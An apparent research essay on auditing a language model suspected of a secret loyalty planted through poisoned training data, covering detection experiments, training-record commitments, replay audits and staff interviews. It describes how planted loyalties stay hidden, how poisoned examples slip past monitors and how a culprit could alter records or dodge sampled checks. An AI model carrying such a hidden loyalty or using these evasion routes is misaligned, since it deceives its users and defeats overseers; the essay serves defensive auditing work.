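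An auditor with access to the weights can study how training changed them from one checkpoint to the next. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that when 5% of the training data was harmful, a score based on those changes ranked a harmful checkpoint above a harmless one about 99.5% of the time. However, 5% of the fictional dataset would be 50,000 examples, 200 times as many as the chief executive used. The method also relies on reference runs whose contents researchers already know, and nobody has a collection of runs that instilled loyalty to this particular man.

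Two other methods show promise under easier conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one that trains the suspect model a little further. It worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had started with 13 but dropped six that did not show their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it. Some failures in other studies that use AuditBench may therefore come from faint behaviours rather than poor auditing.

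In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three eccentric enthusiasms, including one for a fictional brand of dessert, in each of two models. They found internal features that were on average 5 to 22 times as active in text that showed an enthusiasm as in comparison texts, and suppressing those features removed the behaviour completely. However, they found the features with the help of conversations in which the enthusiasm had already appeared. The method would therefore help an auditor confirm a loyalty only after she had triggered it.

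### Loyalty to a politician

Lamerton and Roger came closest to studying a model that serves one person. They used three versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Each version was secretly loyal to the same politician and would encourage users who seemed inclined to extreme action to take it on the politician's behalf. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to trigger it.

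They then gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level they ran five fixed tests, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it, and collected 30 answers per test from each model. They also used Petri to hold 20 longer conversations with each model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection by each fixed test | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little difference from untouched models |
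| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little difference |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | Little difference |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 0–17% | Little difference |
| 5 | Both | 0–33% | Loyal conduct in 40–50% of conversations, but in 70% with one untouched model |

The 17% at level 4 is five of the middle-sized model's 30 answers to direct questions. Across the five tests, only 3–6% of each of the three models' answers at that level gave the model away. Knowing whom the model served was still more useful than knowing when it would act, since the fixed tests found nothing at level 3.

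The results at level 5 were surprisingly mixed, since an auditor who already knows everything only has to confirm the loyalty, which should be easy. The fixed tests never wrongly implicated an untouched model, once the researchers had checked the answers by hand. But in Petri's conversations, the smallest untouched model behaved "loyally" more often than the trained model of the same size (70% versus 40%). Extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from a model that nobody has tampered with, so a shocking transcript proves very little by itself.

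Comparing principals works better. The researchers repeated the fixed tests at level 5 on the middle-sized model, substituting four other politicians for the real principal. They detected the loyalty in 18% of answers about the real principal and apparent loyalty in 4–8% of answers about the others. An auditor could report a difference like that, ideally using a larger sample than the 50 answers per politician used here. When Petri was given the principal but not the activation condition, a similar comparison showed no meaningful difference.

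Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box methods. They think these may do better, because earlier researchers used probes to catch models with simpler backdoors. However, the false alarms in the sandbagging test are a reason for caution. Their models are also small by commercial standards. A larger model might hide a loyalty better, or its loyalty might be broader and show more often, and we can't tell which from these results.

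### What it is worth to suspect the leaders

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the activation condition has to try combinations. Suppose she lists 50 possible principals and 100 activation conditions, and holds 20 conversations for each pair, as Lamerton and Roger did at level 5. She needs

50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 conversations.

AI agents can hold the conversations, but people have to check the results. If each conversation took three minutes to read, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or about 21 weeks for six evaluators. An AI judge could pick out the suspicious ones, but about a third of the answers it flagged in the fixed tests were false alarms.

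When the company's leaders are the suspects, the auditor has fewer possible principals to test. If the chief executive is the only one, she needs 2,000 conversations. She should also test four comparable people, such as the heads of rival companies, to see whether the model treats him differently. That brings the total to 10,000 conversations, which six evaluators could read in about two weeks. Having so few people to test greatly reduces the work, and this is the main practical advantage of investigating a secret loyalty over looking for an unspecified fault.

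However, it does not shorten the list of activation conditions. If the right condition is not among the 100, none of the 10,000 conversations will reveal the loyalty. Realistic lists also grow quickly. Twenty government offices, twenty subjects and five languages make 2,000 combinations, which would take 200,000 conversations to test on five people. And the person who gave the order may not be the principal. A chief executive might have made the model loyal to his company, a political ally or a party, and an auditor who tested only the chief executive's name could clear him by mistake.

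Auditors can best shorten the second list by examining the training data, because the suspect examples may show who has to ask the model, and about what.

### Screening and sampling the data

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether an AI monitor could find the conversations planted in training data to instil the loyalty. They took three datasets with different shares of these poisoned conversations, drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

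| Share of the dataset that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The researchers are right that one genuine hit would be enough to start an investigation. But their finding that monitoring is reliable is based on 15 conversations. One different rating could have changed the result in the last row from one in three to zero. The 95% confidence interval for that row runs from about 6% to 79%, so the apparent decline from row to row may be due to chance.

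The counts allow a rough estimate of how well screening would work at the fictional developer. On average, the three samples of 100 would together contain about 22 poisoned conversations and 278 innocent ones. The monitor gave its top rating to nine of the poisoned conversations, or roughly 40%, and to six of the innocent ones, or about 2%. At those rates, screening the fictional developer's 1,000,000 examples would flag about 100 of the 250 suspect examples and about 20,000 innocent ones, so only about one in 200 flagged examples would be one of the 250.

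That would still be useful as a first pass. Reading the flagged examples at 30 seconds each would take about 170 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the full dataset. The 40% is probably too generous, though, because the poisoned conversations in the experiment encouraged extreme and harmful acts, while an example that recommends one supplier over another would look far tamer.

Data lineage could help sort the flags, unless the accomplices were careful. Suppose the 200 engineers had each added an equal share of the data. Innocent examples would then produce about 100 flags per engineer. If all the suspect examples had come through one account, that account would have about 200 flags and stand out. If the five engineers who knew of the order had divided the work, each would have about 120, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

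The alternative is for the auditor to read a random 10,000 of the examples herself. Each suspect example has a 99% chance of staying out of that sample, so all 250 stay out with a probability of about 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%. That is where the 92% chance of including at least one comes from. Inclusion is not recognition, however. If she recognises a suspect example with probability *r* whenever she reads one, and each recognition is independent of the others, her chance of catching at least one is

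1 − (1 − 0.01*r*)²⁵⁰.

| Chance of recognising a suspect example on reading it | Chance of catching at least one in the sample |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

An auditor who misses most of the suspect examples she reads can sometimes compensate by reading a larger sample. If she recognises one in ten, she would need to read about 119,000 examples to have a 95% chance of catching at least one suspect example. Six evaluators could read that many in about four weeks. If she recognises only one in 100, reading the whole dataset of 1,000,000 examples would give her only about a 92% chance, and a much lower one if the suspect examples all looked alike.

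These calculations also assume that the 1,000,000 examples the company hands over are the ones it trained the model on.

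## Whether training records can bind the developer that keeps them

The fictional chief executive has time to remove the 250 suspect examples before an auditor arrives, and his administrators can alter the logs afterwards. If the company cryptographically commits to a record's contents on the day it makes the record, an outsider can later tell whether anyone has changed them, though cryptography can't stop the executive from deleting files.

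### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash. The digital fingerprints that auditors use to compare weights are hashes.

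A bare hash can give away a short record, though. If a log entry contains only the word "approved" or "rejected", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random number *r* to the record *m* and publishes

*c* = H(*m*, *r*).

This value *c* is the commitment. It is binding, because the developer can't find a different record and random number that give the same *c*. It is also hiding, because an outsider who doesn't know *r* can't test guesses about *m*. To open the commitment, the developer gives the auditor *m* and *r*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients. The system makes a commitment of this kind for every step of training.

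Committing to a million examples separately would leave the developer with a million values to publish. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. Suppose the training data comes in eight batches, with commitments c₁ to c₈. The developer hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains:

- p₁ = H(c₁, c₂), p₂ = H(c₃, c₄), p₃ = H(c₅, c₆), p₄ = H(c₇, c₈)
- q₁ = H(p₁, p₂), q₂ = H(p₃, p₄)
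- root = H(q₁, q₂)

The developer publishes only the root. If an auditor later asks for batch 3, the developer hands over the batch, its random number and the hashes c₄, p₁ and q₂. The auditor computes c₃ from the batch, combines it with c₄ to get p₂, combines that with p₁ to get q₁, and combines that with q₂ to get a root. If this matches the published root, batch 3 was in the data when the developer published it. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other seven batches. The proofs stay short as the data grows. With 1,000,000 examples, each proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

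### Lodging the root in time

A company that holds the only copy of its root could delete the 250 suspect examples, build a new tree from the other 999,750 and give the auditor the new root. Every proof would still check out. So somebody outside the company has to hold the root before anyone inside has a reason to tamper. In practice, companies would have to lodge the root of every run routinely, even when nobody suspects them. A regulator, an audit firm and a rival developer could each keep a dated copy. The root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the data, so the company can't plausibly refuse on grounds of security or trade secrets.

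*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of neural networks, has the developer post a plan before training starts, covering the dataset, model architecture, settings and procedure. The developer later adds a Merkle root for the checkpoints from each pass through the data. Whoever receives the roots should accept only one for each stage. Xia and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on this, because a developer that lodged several roots could wait to see which parts the auditor asked for and then choose which root to open.

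### What to commit

The examples alone are not enough, because a loyalty could enter through several other parts of the process.

| Record | What it would let an auditor check later |
|---|---|
| Training data, in order of use | Whether anyone has added or removed examples since |
| Data filters | What the company screened out, and whether it exempted anything |
| Training code and settings | Whether the run used the data as the company claims |
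| Random seeds | The "random" choices made in training, which a replay has to repeat |
| Reward models (models that score answers during reinforcement learning) | Whether the scoring favoured the principal |
| Checkpoints | When a behaviour first appeared |
| System prompts | Whether standing instructions changed the model's conduct without any change to the weights |
| Approvals and exceptions | Who allowed each change |

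A checkpoint that an auditor can replay from has to contain more than the weights. It also needs the training software's place in the data, the state of its random number generator and the running averages that affect the size of each adjustment. Xia and colleagues commit to all of these. In tests where they left items out of the commitments, the checks failed to detect a different starting model, undeclared batches of data or a forged checkpoint, depending on which item was missing.

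Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving so much at every step would probably create major storage bottlenecks. They are right about pretraining. A full checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes, so saving one at each of 50,000 steps would take 70,000 terabytes. Storage is much less of a problem for post-training, where a hundred full checkpoints would take 140 terabytes, a modest amount for a company of this size. The developer can also save a hash at every step and a full checkpoint only occasionally, since an auditor can regenerate the states in between.

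The data's lineage needs the same protection. Each example's entry should record its origin, changes and use, along with its hash, the time it arrived and the account that added it. For pretraining data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend stable web addresses and timestamps. They also suggest planting known bad samples that the filters should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters.

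Lineage should include any model that wrote some of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the synthetic data it produces. If last year's model wrote 300,000 of the fictional developer's training examples, the auditor would need the record of last year's training as well as a complete record of this year's.

A lineage entry shows which account added an example, but not who was using it. The chief executive could have an accomplice use a colleague's account. A committed entry at least gives the colleague a date and time to check against her calendar, and nobody can secretly change the entry once she objects.

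### Replaying the training

A developer could write down one dataset and train on another, so a record may be false even if nobody has changed it since. An auditor can test for this by repeating some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince an outsider that particular data produced particular weights. In their version, the developer hands over its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data recorded for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

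The two rarely match exactly, even if the company is honest, because computers round their results, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and different chips do them in different orders. This is why, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), comparing outputs alone is not enough.

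Choi and colleagues allow a tolerance for this. They divide the distance between the recomputed and recorded weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small. In their experiments, this test exposed an undeclared 5% addition to one segment's data when the added data came from a different kind of source. But the fictional developer's suspect examples make up only 0.025% of the data, so their effect could fall within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address small additions and so can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

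They also devised a cheaper test that needs no retraining. A model briefly remembers the text it has just trained on better than other text. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

memorisation = (average error on text held out of training) − (error on *d*),

where both errors measure how badly *W* predicts the text. If the record is true, this figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. Checking 1% of the data in each segment is enough to show the pattern, and it exposes checkpoints that somebody made up. It can't reveal data the company left out of the record, because the auditor has no such examples to test.

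A developer with enough time might construct a false training history that ends in the right weights. To make this much harder, Choi and colleagues also derive the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example would change both completely, so the checkpoints would no longer fit the altered dataset.

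### Exact replay

Two projects from 2026 remove the need for a tolerance by making the computer do its sums in a fixed order.

Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the original bit for bit. In a test of the whole system, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and put three deviations into the run or its record. An audit of ten randomly selected steps stopped after catching one, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and targeted checks caught the other two. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, but it needed the same type of chip and the same software as the original run. The fine-tuning also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which makes it much lighter than the post-training of a frontier model.

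In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further by training a model from scratch in a way that others can repeat exactly on different hardware. Their company, Gensyn, published all the pretraining data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or an Nvidia chip and check whether the hashes match. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and took about a month to train on 48 high-end Nvidia chips.

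Exact replay can establish which data went into the model, but an auditor may still not recognise what the model learned from it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such an audit makes it possible to be absolutely certain which biases may be present in the model.

### Proofs, secure chips and signatures

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a statement is true, which anyone can check and which discloses nothing else. It would let a developer show that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the weights or the data. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Even if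 the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step for a 100-billion-parameter model would take more than 100 days.

Their own system proves a narrower claim, that a particular checkpoint got a given score on the auditor's test questions. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't swap in a better-behaved model after seeing them, and the auditor never sees the weights. This could work well for comparing how strongly a model leans towards two suppliers, but it doesn't show how the model came to lean that way. The published timings are sums of measurements on separate operations, made with synthetic numbers, rather than the time taken by one complete proof for a real model.

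Secure hardware, of the kind that Trask and colleagues used for their enclave tests, is much faster. The chip signs a record of what it ran, using a key that the manufacturer built in and the developer can't extract. For training, that record should include the hashes of the starting weights, the data and the finished weights. A signature on the program alone would be of little use, since the same program can train on any data. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for verifying training, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", because it depends on the chip resisting physical and software attacks. That is a serious limitation when the suspect controls physical access to the chip.

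Developers can also sign the hash of a model checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of each checkpoint, its data sources, its settings and its test results. Signing helps against an intruder who substitutes other weights, but not against a chief executive who approves a checkpoint that is already loyal to him.

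| Method | Largest demonstration | Cost | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation test (Choi and colleagues) | Models of up to 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of the training computation | The model probably trained on the declared data, perhaps among other data |
| Exact replay on matching machines (Xia and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model | Training 13–50% slower for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus the replay | The replayed steps match the record |
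| Exact replay on varied hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | Pretraining of a 1.61-billion-parameter model | Training about 5 times as expensive, plus the replay | The same, and outsiders can confirm it on their own machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | A network with 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step | The step followed the declared procedure |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | Estimate for a 13-billion-parameter model | About 131 seconds for a 512-token test | The committed weights really get that score |

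### What a perfect record can leave out

The chief executive of the fictional developer may be guilty even if every hash matches, because a commitment proves only that a record is unchanged.

The record may contain the 250 examples. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, since harmful data passes their checks like any other data if the developer has declared it. The commitment still helps the auditor, because the developer can no longer remove the examples before she reads them.

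The record may also be incomplete. The company could have trained the model on the 250 examples in a separate, unrecorded run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would control training data, noted that a developer might train first on privately scraped data and only then on the data it declared.

One might hope to find the missing run by accounting for all of the company's computing power. The numbers rule this out. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. If the fictional model has 100 billion parameters and its 1,000,000 post-training examples average 100 tokens each, the whole of post-training takes

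6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A large pretraining run might take 10²⁶ operations, so all of post-training takes less than a millionth of that. The 250 suspect examples would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Even a very good inspector, who could account for the company's computing to within one part in a thousand, could miss more than 1,600 runs the size of the entire post-training.

### A chain to the weights in use

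The auditor has to establish only that no undeclared run affected the weights customers use, so she doesn't have to find every run the company ever carried out. She starts from a checkpoint she has reason to trust and replays the declared training segment by segment. The result of each segment has to be identical to the starting point of the next, and the last result has to be identical to the weights in service. If the company trained the model on 250 undeclared examples during any segment, the replayed result of that segment won't match.

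If the chief executive declares the examples, the auditor can read them, and if he leaves them out, the weights won't match the training records.

The auditor has to replay all or nearly all of the segments. An undeclared change breaks the chain in only one place, because later training can proceed correctly from the altered weights and will replay perfectly. If one of *S* segments is false and she replays *s* of them at random, her chance of finding it is *s*/*S*. Replaying 10 segments out of 200 gives her a 5% chance. This rises to about 23% if five segments are false and 41% if ten are, but a careful culprit would alter only one.

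Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps where the company's own measurements looked unusual. This reduced the work an audit required by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered training settings. In a test where the company had skipped some updates, the measurements showed nothing unusual, and the audit took 38% more work than random selection. A few supplier recommendations among thousands of ordinary examples probably wouldn't stand out either.

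Post-training uses so little compute that a hidden run is hard to notice, but this also makes it practical to replay in full. Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible software ran at about 5% of each chip's nominal speed, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second per chip. At that speed, 64 chips could repeat the fictional developer's post-training in a little over five hours. The developer would have to use reproducible arithmetic for the original post-training too. Even if that made post-training take five times as much compute, it would still use only about three millionths as much as the large pretraining run.

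This is an estimate, since nobody has published an exact replay at 100 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model produces its own attempts as it trains. Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover it, since the data isn't known in advance. A developer could record each attempt and its score and commit to them during training. The auditor could then replay every weight update but rerun only a sample of the attempts and the scoring. Sampling would make the evidence weaker, and a large reinforcement learning run could still be too expensive to replay in full.

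Replaying all of pretraining would cost far too much, and replaying a sample would probably miss a single false step. Open-1B's run had roughly 85,000 steps, so an auditor who replayed 850 of them would have a 1% chance of finding it. Gensyn's approach is to have many volunteers each replay a few steps, but a company with secret weights can't do that. It is more practical to start from a pretrained checkpoint whose hash an outsider has held since before the suspected order. The auditor should still test that checkpoint for signs of loyalty, because the chain of training records that starts there can't be used to rule out earlier tampering.

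### Checking what customers get

Finally, the auditor has to connect the weights she replayed to the weights the company uses to serve customers. If the company serves the model exactly as training left it, she can compare hashes. Often it serves a compressed version that needs less compute and has a different hash. The company then has to record the compression so that she can repeat it, like every other step in the chain.

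A hash supplied by the company shows only that it has the right file somewhere. The auditor also needs evidence that the file produced the answers, either from secure hardware or from rerunning some of the queries. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing hosted models, relies on random sampling. If a company alters a share *a* of its answers and each check has a chance *d* of catching an altered one, then a 95% chance of detection takes about

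3 / (*a* × *d*) queries.

If the company alters a tenth of its answers and each check catches only 1% of those, 3,000 queries are enough, however many the company handles in total.

The procurement model would be much harder to catch this way. If the company served altered weights to a single government office, and that office sent one in a million of the service's queries, the auditor would need to sample about 300 million queries from the whole service, but only about 300 from that office alone. So the check has to cover each important customer separately. The customers could run it themselves, which would also avoid showing their data to an outsider.

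The same check should cover system prompts. A line telling the model to prefer one supplier would leave every hash of the weights unchanged.

### Keeping the keys from the executives

An administrator can usually edit a log, reset a colleague's password or issue a new signing key, and an executive can order an administrator to do so. Records therefore can't bind the chief executive if everyone who controls them works for him.

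Banerjee and Aarne suggest several protections that would help if outsiders took part in them. One is write-once storage, which lets a company add entries but not change or delete them. Another is keeping copies in several distant places. An outside custodian should hold at least one copy, and the company's systems should send the custodian each log entry as they create it, because a weekly upload would leave up to a week for editing.

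The custodian needs the records themselves as well as their hashes. A hash can show that a file is missing but can't restore it, and a guilty executive may decide that losing a dataset is less damaging than handing it over. If the company fears leaks, it can encrypt the deposit and split the key among the auditor, a trustee and itself, so that any two of them can open it. The auditor then needs a second share to read trade secrets, and the trustee can supply it if the company refuses. Xia and colleagues' system treats a company's failure to produce a record as grounds for rejection. Auditors should adopt the same rule, with exceptions agreed in advance for data that the law requires the company to delete.

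Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to authorise each change to the data. If the fictional chief executive picks the two approvers, he will pick two of his five accomplices. If a lottery picks them from the 200 engineers, the chance that both are accomplices is 5/200 × 4/199, or about one in 2,000. The lottery and the choice of segments to replay both have to use random numbers that the company doesn't control. Xia and colleagues' design takes its random numbers from a public service that publishes new ones on a schedule, and does so after the developer has sealed its record. Their working prototype, however, generated its own.

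Approvers should carry their signing keys on physical devices, and replacing a lost device should require an outsider's consent. Otherwise, an administrator who can issue new keys can sign for anyone. Releasing a model should also require an outsider's signature.

### If nobody committed the records in time

Most investigations in the near future would probably begin without tamper-proof records of training data. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, suspects that frontier companies don't yet keep them.

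On the day she arrives, the auditor should first have the company make a cryptographic commitment to all its existing data, checkpoints and logs, and lodge the root hash outside the company. This won't expose earlier tampering, but it will make later tampering detectable, and it takes hours rather than months.

An auditor can look for copies of the training records that the company doesn't control. A data supplier may still have the examples it delivered and the order describing them. A cloud provider may hold old backups, and an evaluator may have recorded hashes of earlier checkpoints. If the supplier's copy contains 40 examples that are missing from the company's version, the auditor has evidence of a deletion that the company's internal logs would not have shown.

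Some tests of the training record also work after training has finished. Choi and colleagues found the memorisation pattern in models that another organisation had trained without planning for the test. They could do so because the organisation had kept its checkpoints and published the order of its data. An auditor could run the same test on the fictional developer's saved checkpoints, and approximate replay might reveal a large undeclared change. But both methods could easily miss 250 examples, and a company that has had time to prepare may have altered the checkpoints as well.

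If the training history can't be recovered, the company can repeat post-training from an early checkpoint, using data the auditor has vetted and under commitments lodged outside the company. This would give customers a model whose history is traceable from that checkpoint, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. Repeating post-training wouldn't show who had done what to the old model, so the auditor should keep the old weights as evidence.

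## Whether engineers will speak, and how to interview them

When a company has lost or altered its records, the memories of the engineers who made the model may be the best remaining evidence of who did what to it. Interviews are worth holding even if the records look complete. An executive can give an order in a corridor without leaving a record. A list of 300 training runs doesn't show which ones seemed odd to staff at the time, and an auditor reading an archive can easily miss a dataset that is no longer there. An engineer could fill these gaps in ten minutes by mentioning that a request came from the chief executive's office, that her manager had her skip the usual review for one batch, or that a folder she used in March has disappeared.

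Sydney Von Arx said in the interview that Boise State Public Radio carried that employees "help you find your blind spots". They also know where to look for evidence. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company ran entirely on Slack and that he received about ten emails in his whole time there (quoted in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*). An auditor would have learned almost nothing from his email.

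Useful witnesses may outnumber the people who know the secret. Five engineers at the fictional developer know of the chief executive's order, but others may have noticed one of its effects, such as a batch of data that arrived after the review had closed. If ten of the other 195 did, an auditor who interviews 40 of the 200 engineers at random has about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of them. These witnesses have less to fear from talking because, as far as they know, they took no part in any wrongdoing.

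### Why an engineer might keep quiet

An engineer's obvious fear is dismissal, which is unusually expensive at an AI developer because staff are paid partly in shares that vest (become their own) over several years. An engineer who loses her job usually loses her unvested shares. If she has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a one in five chance that the company will identify and dismiss her for speaking, then speaking costs her $400,000 on average and gains her nothing.

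Until 2024, OpenAI's staff also had reason to worry about losing vested shares. In May of that year, Vox reported that to keep their equity, departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out by Reaction to News* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. According to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, which relays a Bloomberg report, at least one person said they had lost shares worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign. The governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company.

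An engineer may also not know what her contract lets her tell an auditor. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that people who wanted to speak up had no whistleblower protections, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

The closest precedent for interviewing staff about an AI company's chief executive is the inquiry that followed the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. But the Washington Post reported that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites that report and adds that 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Anyone with damaging information would have had to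 give it openly, in a company where nearly every colleague had taken his side. Perhaps nobody had any, but these conditions made it hard for the inquiry to find out.

The five engineers at the fictional developer have another reason to stay silent, because some of them carried out the order and may fear prosecution more than losing their shares.

### Whose lawyer is in the room

When a company investigates itself, its own lawyers usually hold the interviews. In the United States they begin with an Upjohn warning, which takes its name from a Supreme Court decision of 1981, *Upjohn Co. v. United States*. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to foreign officials. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent questionnaires to managers and interviewed staff, and the tax authority demanded his records. The Court held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps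 confidential talks between lawyers and clients out of court, could cover what employees at any level told the company's lawyers. The client, however, was the company. Before asking anything, a company lawyer therefore explains that:

- the lawyer represents the company, not the employee;
- privilege protects the conversation, but it belongs to the company alone;
- the company may give up the privilege and pass on what the employee said to anyone, including prosecutors, without the employee's consent;
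- the employee should keep the conversation confidential, so that the privilege survives.

This warning is fair, since it stops employees from mistaking the company's lawyer for their own. It also gives an engineer good reason to say as little as possible. The lawyer's duty is to the company rather than to its chief executive, and a lawyer who learns that the chief executive has done something seriously wrong should normally tell the board. But the engineer can't make the lawyer do this, and the company's senior lawyer probably reports to the suspect.

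A guilty chief executive could also have company lawyers interview the five before the auditor arrives. He might learn who was wavering, and the company could claim privilege for the lawyers' notes. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, METR does not get privileged material.

The *Upjohn* decision helps auditors in a way engineers may not know about, because the privilege protects a conversation with a company lawyer but not the underlying facts. An order doesn't become privileged because an engineer told a company lawyer about it. Her employment contract may still restrict what she can tell a private auditor, which is one reason she needs her own lawyer.

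### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on that investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that OpenAI gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He also wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed that OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

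Balesni's similar account appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he said he had never done. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which draws on an Associated Press report, says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three researchers said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives.

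OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It described a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not publish details. Thezvi sympathises with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

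Outsiders can't tell from this evidence who is right. Korbak and Balesni describe conversations that only they and OpenAI heard, and OpenAI has asked people to trust an investigation they can't read. But in both accounts, people whose work brought them into contact with outside evaluators lost their jobs over how they handled information, and that matters more than the dispute to an engineer deciding whether to talk to an auditor. Two of those people say they still don't know what they did wrong. If that is true, their former colleagues can't know which conversations are safe.

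The three made this point themselves in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which became public on 8 October. They wrote that the company's statements had made their colleagues "afraid to speak", and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Nobody has measured how many employees have stopped speaking up.

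OpenAI gave a partial answer in November with the terms for its embedded assessors. Apollo's list of approved employees is clear enough, but falls well short of the open dialogue the letter asked for. Korbak called Altman's September promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise". In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

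The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek sworn testimony from employees. Some may find that easier than a voluntary interview, because they can tell their colleagues that a subpoena left them no choice.

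### When the company must confirm what its staff said

Apollo's agreement also requires it to have independent proof or OpenAI's formal attestation before it can publish what employees tell it.

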